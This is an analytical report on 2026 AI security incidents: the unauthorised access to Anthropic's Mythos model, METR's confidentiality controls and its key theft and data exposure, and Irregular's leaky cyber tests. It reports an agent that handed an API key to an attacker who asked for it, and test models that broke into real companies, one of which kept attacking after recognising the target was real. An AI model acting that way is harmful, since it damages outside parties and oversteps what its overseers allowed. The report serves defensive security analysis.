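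Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" and had found no evidence that the activity had affected its own systems. It did not confirm the access. The danger of Mythos was that someone could use it to attack other people's computers, so an intruder could have done serious harm just by sending it requests, without touching anything else at Anthropic.

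The group's members seem to have been enthusiasts who wanted to try new models, which is probably the main reason the incident ended well. There is no public report that they used Mythos to attack anyone, but outsiders can't check how they used it. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* noted that nobody had publicly confirmed the scope, duration or extent of the access. If a few hobbyists could get in on the first day, a foreign intelligence service might have done the same, and it would not have shown Bloomberg its access as the group did.

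Some commentators thought the incident mattered less than the model. A second article in Fortune argued that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed. This is a reason to give defenders access early, as Project Glasswing did, and to care about who else gets access. Defenders keep their head start only until attackers get the same model.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its inquiry. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the company has since opened the successor model, Mythos 5, to more corporate security teams for finding flaws. That expansion came in August, with safeguards and required human review. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system introduced in September that combines zero data retention with automated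 monitoring for misuse. It is unclear whether the Discord incident prompted either change. Human review of the model's findings would not have stopped the group, because its members could have skipped it.

### Where the chain could have broken

If Fortune's account is right, a corrupted security scanner contributed, through a chain of events involving several companies, to unauthorised users gaining access to one of the most restricted AI models in the world. At each step, a fairly ordinary control might have stopped the chain. LiteLLM's explanation supports the first two controls below. The others are inferences from press reports, since neither Anthropic nor its vendor has published what protections it had.

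| What happened | What might have stopped it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The corrupted scanner took LiteLLM's publishing passwords | Short-lived passwords that the scanner could not read | LiteLLM |
| Mercor ran the poisoned library | Pinning, or a delay before installing new versions | LiteLLM |
| Thieves copied Mercor's files | Device checks, download alerts, separate storage for each client | Analysis |
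| The group guessed the model's location | An unpredictable address | Analysis |
| The contractor's access worked for Mythos | Separate credentials for each model | Analysis |
| Other people in the group used the model | Device checks | Analysis |
| They continued for two weeks | Usage alerts | Analysis |

Separate credentials for each model would probably have done the most to protect Mythos, because someone who guessed a model's location still couldn't use it without the right credentials. The group apparently had to guess Mythos's location, which suggests that nobody had given it to the contractor and that the contractor was not supposed to use the model. If so, the servers should have refused the contractor's account even when the guess was right. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* similarly points to the risk of relying on vendor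 environments instead of technical controls. But separate credentials would not have helped if the vendor had approval to use Mythos and shared one login among its staff.

An unpredictable address is a weaker protection, because more than 40 organisations needed to know where to find Mythos, and an address that so many people use soon turns up in emails, settings and logs. Mythos seems to have required an account but had a guessable address, the opposite of the problem with Scale's Google Docs. A random address takes almost no effort to set up and would have slowed the group down, so it is worth having as long as the developer doesn't rely on it.

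Device checks allow an account to work only from computers the company has registered. They would have stopped the contractor from sharing access just by giving friends a login, and might have stopped a thief from using Mercor's stolen passwords on another machine. They would not have stopped the contractor from typing in requests for the group. They are also less effective against malicious code running on an approved computer, as the poisoned LiteLLM was.

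Usage alerts might have cut the two weeks to a few hours. OpenAI ended the Sora leak after about three hours, but those leakers had announced it publicly. The Discord group kept quiet, and the public learned of its access only because someone talked to Bloomberg. The simplest alert would flag any request to Mythos from an account outside the approved organisations, although a developer that can detect such a request could just as easily block it. Alerts are more useful when an account has permission but behaves strangely, for example by sending requests at odd hours or from a new country. The developer can detect such behaviour from a record of who used which model and when, even if it has agreed not to store what they wrote.

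Alerts could have helped at Mercor too. Copying four terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine hours, which gives a security team some time to notice. A thief copying from one cloud account to another could finish much faster, and a thief who only wanted a list of model names would need to copy very little.

A developer could also use fewer vendors. Fewer contractors would then have accounts, lowering the chance that one of them belongs to a group that collects unreleased models. But each remaining vendor would hold more secrets. Dropping Mercor might not have helped, because the next vendor might also have used LiteLLM.

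Contracts don't extend very far down the supply chain either. Anthropic can demand security standards from a vendor and sue if the vendor ignores them, but the vendor usually has no such agreement with the people who write the free software it uses, since open-source licences commonly disclaim liability. A developer could ask each vendor for a list of the software it relies on, which would at least speed up the search after an attack. But the list would have to include several levels of dependencies to be much use, and Mercor may well not have known that LiteLLM depended on Trivy.

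## How one evaluator protects secrets, and its two near-misses in 2026

In February 2026, METR described the confidentiality levels, codenames and access controls it uses to protect the secrets of developers whose models it tests (METR, 2026). The next month, attackers stole one of its API keys and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. In May, attackers probed a public web tool that had a bug which could have let them read outputs from sensitive models. METR believes they didn't read any, and considers both incidents near-misses.

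### Who may know what

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". The levels cover its funding, policy work and relationships with developers as well as the models it tests. The most restricted information, which only the researchers directly involved may know, includes what a non-public model can do, when METR will test it and which company made it. More of the staff can see METR's own methods and test tasks, much of which it eventually publishes.

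The name of each Slack channel and document starts with its secrecy level, so nobody has to remember it. This helps prevent an ordinary kind of leak, in which someone pastes a fact into the wrong place. Staff also can't share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing. Scale AI, by contrast, routinely gave contractors documents that anyone with the link could open.

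Only the people evaluating a model can send it requests or read its answers. This limits what a careless or dishonest colleague could reveal, and what a thief could get by taking over one researcher's account.

Each non-public model also gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Researchers use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Someone who overhears them on a train, or an intruder who searches their messages for "OpenAI", should learn very little. Scale's codenames failed partly because contractors could ask the chatbot who had made it. METR's should work better because colleagues outside the evaluation can't talk to the model.

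Code could also reveal a secret model. METR publishes the code of its agents, and its core team shares the code for analysing results. To test a model, the evaluation team may have to add its name, address or special settings to the code, and in a shared copy these changes would show colleagues that a test was under way. For each evaluation, METR therefore makes a secret copy of both sets of code that only the evaluation team can open. Even a name can help an outsider. The group that reached Claude Mythos reportedly guessed its location from the way Anthropic named other models.

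### Leaks in conversation

A researcher can give away a secret by answering a harmless question truthfully. Suppose a journalist asks every month whether METR has a new model from Google. If the researcher says "no" whenever that is true and "I can't comment" otherwise, then "I can't comment" means yes. METR calls this revealing information by exclusion, and it warns staff not to confirm that they don't have access to something. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving the same answer every time, even when the truth would do no harm.

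General remarks can leak information in much the same way. METR's staff may point out what is missing from a developer's published safety policy, or compare published test results. But outside official communications, they should not say that no developer has a model that comes close to doing a certain task. A listener who knows that METR tests unreleased models could take this as information about those models.

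METR's researchers are among the few outsiders who know what unreleased models can do, so they are well placed to notice when the public debate is out of date. The policy stops them from saying so informally, and a formal report may take months.

METR also warns about less obvious ways to leak information. A calendar event's title may appear on the screen outside a meeting room, and the room may not be soundproof. A researcher who forecasts a release date on a public prediction market may reveal inside knowledge, because other forecasters can see the prediction and copy it.

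New staff practise for these situations in one-to-one training, where they answer sensitive questions live in a realistic setting. The policy gives them standard replies. Practice probably helps, since someone improvising may hesitate at the wrong moment or say too much to avoid seeming rude. METR also checks backgrounds and references before hiring. These checks may keep out someone with a history of dishonesty, but they can't predict who will develop a grievance later, as the Sora artists did.

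Staff can report confidentiality slips in a dedicated Slack channel. METR logs slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong, which can prevent repeat leaks if people admit their mistakes. METR tries to encourage this by publicly appreciating staff who handle secrets carefully.

### Logins, devices and alerts

METR's technical controls are mostly for keeping out thieves, though some also limit what an insider can take. METR doesn't spell out the purpose of every control, but most are fairly clear:

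| Control | Leak it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Staff log in with FIDO2, a standard that relies on a physical key or registered device and works only on the genuine website | A thief tricks someone into giving up a password, or reuses one stolen elsewhere |
| Most services accept only approved devices | A thief uses a stolen login on another computer |
| An internal server checks permission for each request to a model | Someone inside the network uses a model they have no right to use |
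| Staff computers run only approved programs and browser extensions | Malicious software copies files or keys |
| Some documents can be decrypted only on authorised devices | Someone gets into the storage account and reads the files |
| A central system collects logs and escalates alerts that nobody has resolved within 12 hours | An intruder goes unnoticed |

Several of these controls, in particular device checks and separate permissions for each model, are similar to those that might have protected Mythos. But METR's controls protect only the computers and accounts it manages.

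In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), the outside auditor Insight Assurance judged that METR's security controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. This was a SOC 2 Type 1 report, which assesses the design of controls on a single date. It did not test whether the controls worked over a period of months, as a Type 2 report would.

The audit covered METR's main evaluation platform, but not the sandboxes where its developers try out code. The theft in March began on a researcher's personal server, so even a Type 2 audit of the same platform would probably have missed the problem.

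### Four categories of data

In its account of the two incidents, METR (2026) used a simpler classification than its six levels. It divides the data and credentials METR works with into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

1. **Published:** anything METR has made public, such as evaluation results.
2. **Generic model access:** unpublished results and outputs from public models, and API keys for those models.
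3. **Sensitive model access:** results and outputs from non-public models, any output that includes a hidden chain of thought, and keys that give access to these or to models without their usual safeguards.
4. **Highly sensitive information:** facts about a model's architecture or training, release dates, and incidents inside a developer.

METR keeps categories 3 and 4 behind strict barriers and makes categories 1 and 2 easy for its researchers to use. This is sensible, since researchers who must get permission for everything will work slowly or look for ways around the rules.

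METR ranks a release date above a key to a model without safeguards, which is perhaps surprising because a criminal would much rather have the key. One possible reason is that a developer can cancel a stolen key but can't make a competitor forget a training method. The order also matches what developers probably worry about most. METR says that the categories are simplified and that differences within them are increasingly important.

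### March: a key on a personal server

In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had no access to anything in categories 3 or 4, but the server held a key to METR's account for public models.

The researcher deliberately put the server on the public internet, behind a Google login. The application was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI had written the code from the researcher's descriptions. It had a fail-open flaw, so when the login check stopped working, the application let everybody in. Nothing warned the researcher, and the server stayed open for several days.

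METR suspects the attacker found it through certificate transparency lists. These are public records of the certificates that websites obtain for encrypted connections, so a new site can appear in them soon after it is set up. An attacker can search the lists for names that suggest AI agents and visit those sites to look for keys.

The attacker got the key simply by asking one of the agents for it. They also added their own login credential to the server so that they could return even if the researcher fixed the Google login. They used the stolen key for three weeks.

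METR's separation of data worked well here. The researcher was not cleared for sensitive models, so the key gave access only to models that any paying customer could use. The same mistake by someone on an evaluation team, with a key to a non-public model, could have caused a serious leak. METR's other controls might still have prevented it, because its researchers reach models through an internal server that checks each request.

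The $600,000 is what a customer would have paid for the credits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that this was not a direct financial loss, because the developer had given METR the credits for free. The developer still had to supply the computing power. METR has not said what the attackers used the models for.

### Why nobody noticed for three weeks

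The attackers used an average of nearly $29,000 of credits a day. Most organisations of METR's size would have noticed when the bill arrived, but METR was not billed for these credits. This also meant that spending had no natural limit, and at the time METR had no way to set one for this kind of key.

METR's researchers were also accustomed to heavy usage, because they run large evaluations that consume huge numbers of tokens, the fragments of text that developers count to measure and charge for use. A sudden increase could easily have been a colleague's experiment.

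Developers limit how many requests an account can make in a given time, so heavy use often produces error messages. METR's staff saw these messages so often when testing unreleased models that they had learned to ignore them, and many were false alarms. Only some users of METR's internal dashboard could see when the developer was refusing requests because of this limit, so most of the staff could not tell that something was wrong.

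METR had described its central logs and automatic alerts a month earlier, but they evidently did not detect the unusual use of this key. METR has since set up monitoring for such use.

By METR's account, METR recognised the problem and told the developer, but the developer could have noticed too, since every request went to its servers. In October 2026, an intruder used a key from an inactive account to enter some internal test workspaces at Comet, which makes software for evaluating AI applications, and obtained 29 API keys. In that case, an AI provider alerted Comet to the unusual activity, according to *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026). A developer may find unusual activity harder to spot with a tester like METR, whose normal use is so irregular, but METR could tell it in advance when a large evaluation will run.

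### May: transcripts in the wrong database

In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried passwords stolen from other websites, and sent phishing messages to its staff. METR's FIDO2 logins defend well against the last two methods because they don't depend on a password that someone can steal.

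Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for querying one of its databases. The tool was part of a public website where people can read transcripts of AI agents at work. By default it returned only published data, but a bug made it possible to read unpublished evaluation data.

The database was supposed to contain nothing more sensitive than category 2, but someone had put some category 3 data in it by mistake. Either of METR's two barriers would have kept the sensitive outputs out of the public's reach, but the bug broke one and this mistake broke the other.

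Separation depends on people or software putting each item in the right place, and a misplaced item is hard to notice. The March theft eventually showed up in METR's usage, but a sensitive transcript in the wrong database causes no errors and costs nothing, so it can stay there until somebody happens to look.

An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it to METR, which took the tool offline and paid a reward. METR had already taken the tool down once, in the first days after the tip-off, but put it back a few days later without noticing the bug.

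The attackers had sent requests to the tool in passing, before METR knew about their campaign. METR says there is no indication that they found the bug or read any non-public data. It considers it highly unlikely that the attackers reached the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to discover the bug, exploit it, work out which transcripts were sensitive, and download them without once causing an error message.

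This argument is fairly convincing, because someone exploring an unfamiliar database by trial and error will usually make mistakes. But it depends on METR's records being complete, and METR later extended its logging of database queries, which suggests there were some gaps. The attackers were also using agents to look for this kind of flaw, and at least one outsider found it.

At worst, the attackers would have obtained outputs but not keys, so they could not have used the models themselves. But a stolen transcript might have contained a hidden chain of thought or shown what an unreleased model could do. METR has not said which developers' data was in the database. It said it alerted the developer concerned after the March theft, but did not say whether it alerted the developers whose outputs it exposed in May.

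### What METR changed

After the March theft METR cancelled all of the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the server, and wiped the researcher's laptop after copying it for the investigation. It then made some broader changes:

- It clarified and expanded its rules about putting METR's keys or data on other people's computers.
- Researchers must go through a security review before they put an application on the public internet.
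- METR added spending alerts to its keys where it could, and reduced the number of false alarms.

The security review is probably the most useful of these, since a reviewer might have tested what happened when the login failed. The rule about personal servers works only if people follow it, so a technical restriction would be stronger. METR could ask the developer for keys that work only from METR's own network. A key copied to a personal server would then be useless to both the researcher and a thief.

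In May, METR turned off nearly all of its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone. This must have interrupted a lot of work. It was a cautious choice, especially in the month METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which four developers had shared non-public information.

METR now runs its public applications in a separate environment that has no route to its internal systems. This addresses the cause of the May incident better than fixing the bug did, because a future bug in a public tool could not expose data on the internal systems. It would not protect a sensitive transcript that someone copied into the public environment.

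METR has also hired a security lead, shut down systems it no longer needed, shortened the life of its credentials, and reduced what each one can do. A key that expired after a day would have been much less useful to the thief in March.

### How far to trust METR's account

Nearly everything known about the two incidents comes from METR. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* and Infosecurity Magazine both covered them, but relied on METR's report and added no new evidence.

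METR's security consultant, Calif, checked METR's findings about the March theft and made its own assessment of what the attackers had compromised. Calif also tested METR's defences after the May attack. Its work is a useful second opinion, but METR pays the firm and has since hired it for more work.

METR also showed the report to several AI companies before publishing it, and in response made what it called minor wording changes, which it did not specify. The companies had an interest in the wording because some of the exposed outputs may have come from their models. METR also had an interest in it, because developers might stop giving it access if they thought it was careless.

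Still, the report seems candid. METR admitted that an agent handed over the key when asked, and that METR itself had stored sensitive data in the wrong place and restored a faulty tool during an attack. It mentioned restoring the tool only in a footnote and could easily have left it out. The report is also much more informative than anything Mercor or Anthropic has published about their own incidents.

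It came out on 31 August, at least five months after the theft began. Some delay is reasonable while an organisation investigates and repairs its systems. But other evaluators use similar tools and make similar mistakes, and an earlier warning about fail-open logins might have saved one of them from the same attack.

### What other evaluators publish

Apollo Research has published less detail than METR. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to lower the level has to justify the change. This default keeps a project protected if a researcher forgets to classify it, but it might also keep harmless results secret longer than necessary.

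Apollo describes its technical controls only in general terms, such as strong authentication and logging, and invites partners with concerns to ask for details. In November 2025, it was still working towards SOC 2 Type II and two international certifications.

METR's published description of its defences helps other testers, who can copy the system, more than it helps attackers. Most of what METR has published is standard practice, and an attacker gains little from learning that it uses codenames. There is still a reasonable case for saying little, since a description of an organisation's defences can help an attacker plan, and METR's audit report names the products it uses for passwords and device management.

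The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes changes the institute made after its own agents acted against real people during a cyber test. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and reconsidered how it designs them. These measures mainly protect outsiders from the models, whereas METR's February post dealt mostly with protecting the models and their developers' secrets.

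In July, AISI also published an account of an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. This seems like a good idea for any evaluator, because the attackers who probed METR were already using agents to look for such mistakes, and an evaluator can give its own agents access to settings and code that outsiders can't see.

These organisations are hard to rank because they describe different things and follow no common standard. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to start developing one in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British think tank RUSI. The report drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and had support from Google. Its seven categories of risk include credential compromise, which happened to METR in March, and accidental exposure, which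 happened in May. It also assigns some preventive tasks to developers, some to evaluators, and some to both.

### Who should pay

METR can probably afford good security. In 2025 it had about 30 staff and listed no dedicated security job among their roles. It now has a security lead and plans to hire a full-time engineer. METR's new funding commitments should easily cover both, though two people would be a large share of a staff of 30.

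Security is harder for smaller evaluators. Apollo Research advertised for its "first dedicated security hire", who would report to the chief executive and deal with its partners' security teams. A group of five researchers could hardly justify such a job. Much of the cost of security is also fixed, so an audit or a monitoring system for ten people costs more than a tenth of what it would for a hundred.

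Developers are the obvious people to pay for an evaluator's security, because the secrets are theirs and they have the most money. Apollo charges its clients fair market value and refuses any payment that depends on the result, so it can include security in its price. Most auditors work this way. But an evaluator that has hired security staff because of one client's contract has more to lose by annoying that client.

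METR takes no payment from developers, even for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Donors therefore pay to protect the secrets of companies far richer than they are, which seems unfair but keeps METR more independent. METR is not completely independent, because it accepts free model credits from developers, enough that a theft used up $600,000 of them in three weeks.

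Developers could also help without giving evaluators money. They could issue keys that expire quickly, stop at a spending limit, and work only from approved networks. A developer has to build these features only once for all its testers, and a spending limit alone would have ended the March theft much sooner. Evaluators would have less to protect, and a spending limit seems unlikely to influence their conclusions as long as it is high enough for the tests.

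Governments can pay for tools that everyone shares. AISI made its evaluation software, Inspect, freely available in 2024, and METR's current platform is based on it. In June 2026 AISI released an "Engineering Playbook", which covers where to run untrusted code and how to log requests to models. A small evaluator would still need someone who knows how to set these up, but would not have to design them.

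Developers should not demand the same defences from every tester, whoever pays for them. Hurel and colleagues list proportionality among the principles for securing access. A specialist who spends a week asking a nearly finished model about chemistry needs a short-lived key and a secure laptop, but does not need six confidentiality levels. If developers required METR's whole system from everyone, only a handful of large evaluators would remain, and attackers would know which organisations to target.

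## The Irregular test failures and who was told, 2026

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises at Irregular, a commercial firm that tests unreleased models for several developers. This happened because Irregular's test machines had an internet connection that should have been closed. Unlike METR's near-misses, which put developers' secrets at risk, these failures harmed companies outside the tests, and the developers' secrets seem to have stayed safe.

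Irregular describes the failures as one problem, but the public heard about them from four developers over seven weeks. During that time, Irregular would not say whether it had other affected clients. The hacked companies that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so they depended on someone involved in the tests to tell them.

### How the tests reached real companies

In these exercises, a model plays an attacker on a simulated network and has to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. When Claude came across real systems online, it mostly assumed they were part of the exercise.

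The failures caused limited damage. In the most serious case Anthropic found, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, software that Claude had published online ran on 15 real systems. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had entered one real website and that Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data.

Irregular explained the failures on 14 August in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It had invented a company for one exercise without realising that the name matched a real web domain, and models from several developers attacked the real domain. Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of intended attacks, which makes an attack on a real target hard to spot.

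This is a fair account of why the logs were hard to read. But if the network was meant to be sealed, an alarm only had to detect traffic leaving it, not distinguish a simulated attack from a real one.

It is less clear who should have closed the connection. Anthropic called the problem a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and listed checks that either could have made. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CTV News. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cited an unnamed source who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically did have internet access. The contracts and test plans might settle the question, but they aren't public.

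### Who knew, and when

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July of a separate incident, in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, prompted Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs. Within a day of starting, Anthropic had found three incidents, all in Irregular's test environment. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it later found a fourth, from January. Google's case emerged last. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, included statements from both Google and Irregular.

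| Date in 2026 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems | Stan |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic found in July | Anthropic |
| May | Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems | Sabin |
| 23 July | Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cyber tests | Anthropic |
| 24 July | Anthropic identified three incidents | Anthropic |
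| 27 July | Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the three affected organisations, but could not reach one | Anthropic |
| 29 July | Irregular notified OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular had notified all relevant developers, by its own account | The Straits Times |
| 30 July | Anthropic told the public and named Irregular | Anthropic |
| 4 August | OpenAI told the public, adding that the affected outsiders already knew | OpenAI |
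| 5 August | Meta confirmed that its model had hacked another company | CTV News |
| 14 August | Irregular published its own account, adding that the affected parties knew | Irregular |
| August | Anthropic discovered the January incident | Stan |
| 9 September | Anthropic disclosed the January incident | Stan |
| 18 September | Google confirmed its three incidents, adding that the companies knew | The Straits Times |

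The events of late July show how useful disclosure can be. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find the open connection within three days, and Anthropic's warning to Irregular led to the discovery of OpenAI's own case two days later. Without the announcement, Irregular might well have kept running tests with the connection open, since nobody had noticed it in the previous six months.

Much less is public about when the victims were told. Anthropic contacted them three days after finding the incidents, which was reasonably quick, although on 30 July it was still trying to reach one of them. OpenAI did not give a date or say who made contact. Google's security team contacted the three companies its model had entered, according to Sabin, but Google gave no date either. If Google first learned of the incidents in late July, those companies were not told about the May intrusions for at least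 two months. CPO Magazine noted that Meta gave almost no details about the company its model had hacked.

Some of the people affected may still not know. Anthropic informed the operators of the public software index where Claude had published its package. One of the 15 systems that ran the package belonged to a company Anthropic contacted. Anthropic did not say whether it had traced the owners of the other 14, which could be hard to do.

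Late notice can hurt a victim even when the intruder meant no harm. Claude had collected login details from some of these companies, which presumably remained in the test records. If someone had stolen those records, as happened with Mercor's files, they could have used any login the owner hadn't known to change. If the database held personal data, the company might also have been legally required to warn its customers, which it couldn't do until it learned of the intrusion.

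The number of victims is also unclear. The disclosures add up to eight companies, not counting January: three for Anthropic, three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. The true total is probably lower, because models from several developers attacked the same company. Each developer could see only what its own model had done, so only Irregular was in a position to tell that company about all the intrusions at once.

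### What Irregular would say about other clients

In early August a reporter asked Irregular whether the developers already named were the only ones affected. Its spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The spokesperson said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether "issues" meant faults in the test environment or undisclosed incidents.

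This was frustrating for the public but defensible for a firm with confidential clients. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) pointed out that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer. If Irregular had admitted that there was another client, many people would have guessed which one, and denying it would have been a lie. For this reason, METR trains its staff to give the same non-answer in every case.

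Irregular was less careful on 14 August, when it wrote in the summary at the top of its post that it had timed the report "to follow public comments from all relevant customers". Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had commented by then, so a reader would naturally have concluded that there was no fourth relevant customer.

Google's confirmation five weeks later showed that this was wrong. Irregular agreed that the Gemini incidents involved the same problem and said it had notified all relevant developers in late July. By its own account, it had known that Google was affected for at least two weeks when it published the post.

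Further down, Irregular wrote instead that it had waited for "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosure processes. That version was accurate, and a very attentive reader might have wondered who the others were. Whoever wrote the summary may have simplified the sentence without thinking about Google. Irregular may also have meant "relevant" more narrowly, though it is hard to find a meaning that excludes Google, since Google's tests also used a fictional company with a real company's name. Whatever the reason, the summary was worse than another refusal to comment would have been.

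It also weakens Irregular's later assurance, in September, that all relevant developers knew. That statement doesn't give a number, and the word "relevant" had already misled readers once. Four developers may well be the full list, but Irregular's wording isn't good evidence for that.

Irregular was also vague about the number of incidents. It wrote that the problem came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the developers' disclosures did not concern materially separate incidents. But Anthropic had reported three incidents in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

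Woodward also thought one of Irregular's reassurances could mislead people. Irregular said it had found no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. This was probably true, but Irregular's customers were the AI developers, and the companies that the models hacked had never been among them.

One of the criticisms in the article may be unfair or out of date. The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether the affected outsiders had been told, but Irregular says twice in the post on its website that they had. Either the reporter missed this or Irregular added it later.

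### A vendor's conflicting duties

A testing firm with several clients owes secrecy to each of them. Irregular's contracts are not public, but if they resemble the terms OpenAI has published for its suppliers, even its findings belong to the client's confidential information. When something goes wrong, at least three groups have a claim to hear about it:

- **Victims** need to close the hole, change their passwords and check what the model took.
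- **Other clients** need to know whether their own models did the same thing.
- **The public** needs to know how often tests of dangerous models go wrong, and who is responsible.

The secrecy also binds only the tester. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all named Irregular, and Meta blamed it. If a client did ask for internet access, Irregular could not easily have said so without revealing details of that client's tests. The public heard partly through Sabin's unnamed source that the two sides had misunderstood each other.

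#### The case for letting clients go first

The developer usually knows the most about what its model did. Anthropic found the first incidents in its own records after Irregular had missed them for months, and Anthropic could explain how each model had reasoned. If Irregular had announced the problem alone, it might have got important details wrong.

An announcement by the vendor could also reveal a non-public model. One of Anthropic's incidents involved an internal research model, and Google did not identify the Gemini model involved, according to *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (Thubron, 2026). If the vendor announced that a developer's model had failed a test in May, competitors would learn that the developer had a model ready to test then.

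Developers might also give less access to testers who embarrass them, or stop hiring them. But the bad publicity does not seem to have hurt Irregular. The company was worth $450 million in September 2025, and Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, later reported that it was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation. Its technology chief, Omer Nevo, told Globes that the publicity had done no damage. However, Irregular had let its clients speak first, so its success doesn't show how clients would treat a vendor that spoke before they did.

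There is also a case for protecting the victims' identities. Anthropic declined to name the companies its models had hacked, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and withheld most of its transcripts to protect those companies. Irregular wrote that the domain its fictional company shared with a real one lacked several common security practices. Naming the domain would have encouraged other attackers.

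#### The case against

When each client discloses separately, the public doesn't get the full picture until the last one does. Irregular told Google in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Meta also confirmed its case after a press report, in The Information, as Willison noted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. So two of the four developers went public only after journalists had the story. Nothing obliged them to disclose the incidents, though they may have been planning to do so anyway.

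Separate announcements also made one badly configured test environment look like four developers losing control of four models. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, observed that the first is a problem of managing suppliers, while the second is about what models can do. People reading the news in early August could easily have worried about the models and missed the supplier problem. They had some reason to worry about the models too, because one of Anthropic's continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

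The delay probably did less harm to other testers. Anthropic had explained the open connection on 30 July and urged other developers to search their records, so a careful evaluator could have checked its own machines that week. Google's announcement added little about how to prevent the problem, but it mattered more for judging how widespread the problem was and whether Google could be trusted to report such things unprompted.

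A fuller account would also help outsiders who suspect an intrusion. A company that found strange activity in its logs from May would have had no reason to connect it with an AI test. *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, quotes Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, as saying "there are victims of these models we might not know about".

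#### What a vendor could say without naming anyone

Most of what outsiders needed to know did not identify a client, so the two sides conflict less than they seem to. Irregular could have published the dates when its test machines were connected to the internet, how many organisations models had entered, and how many of those it had managed to contact. It could also have told a victim that a model under test had broken in, and what the model took, without revealing whose model it was.

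By 4 August, Irregular had told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers' models in the same test environment. OpenAI did not report whether Irregular had named those developers.

There was also little technical reason to wait. The usual 90-day limit on keeping a flaw secret exists to allow time for a fix, and Irregular said it had already fixed this one before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. Irregular might have needed a few weeks to finish counting, but it did not need that time to protect anybody from the flaw.

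A developer and a vendor could settle all this in the contract before any test begins. The contract might require the vendor to tell victims immediately and other clients within a few days, and allow it to publish an anonymous account after 30 days. In its own post, Irregular called for something more modest, a framework agreed in advance for sharing evidence such as transcripts. A client could still be identified, especially when the vendor lists only a handful of customers on its website. That risk seems reasonable when the model being tested can break into other people's computers.

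### What the law required

American law on AI incidents probably did not require any of these announcements. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the think tank LawAI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. They wrote about the attack on Hugging Face before the Irregular incidents were public, but their analysis applies to those incidents too.

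All three laws require frontier model developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Exposing a few hundred rows of data falls far short of those three categories.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and it must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the Hugging Face attack met these conditions, even though OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sealed environment. The Irregular cases seem even less likely to meet them, because the connection was already open and Anthropic found no deliberate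 attempt to escape.

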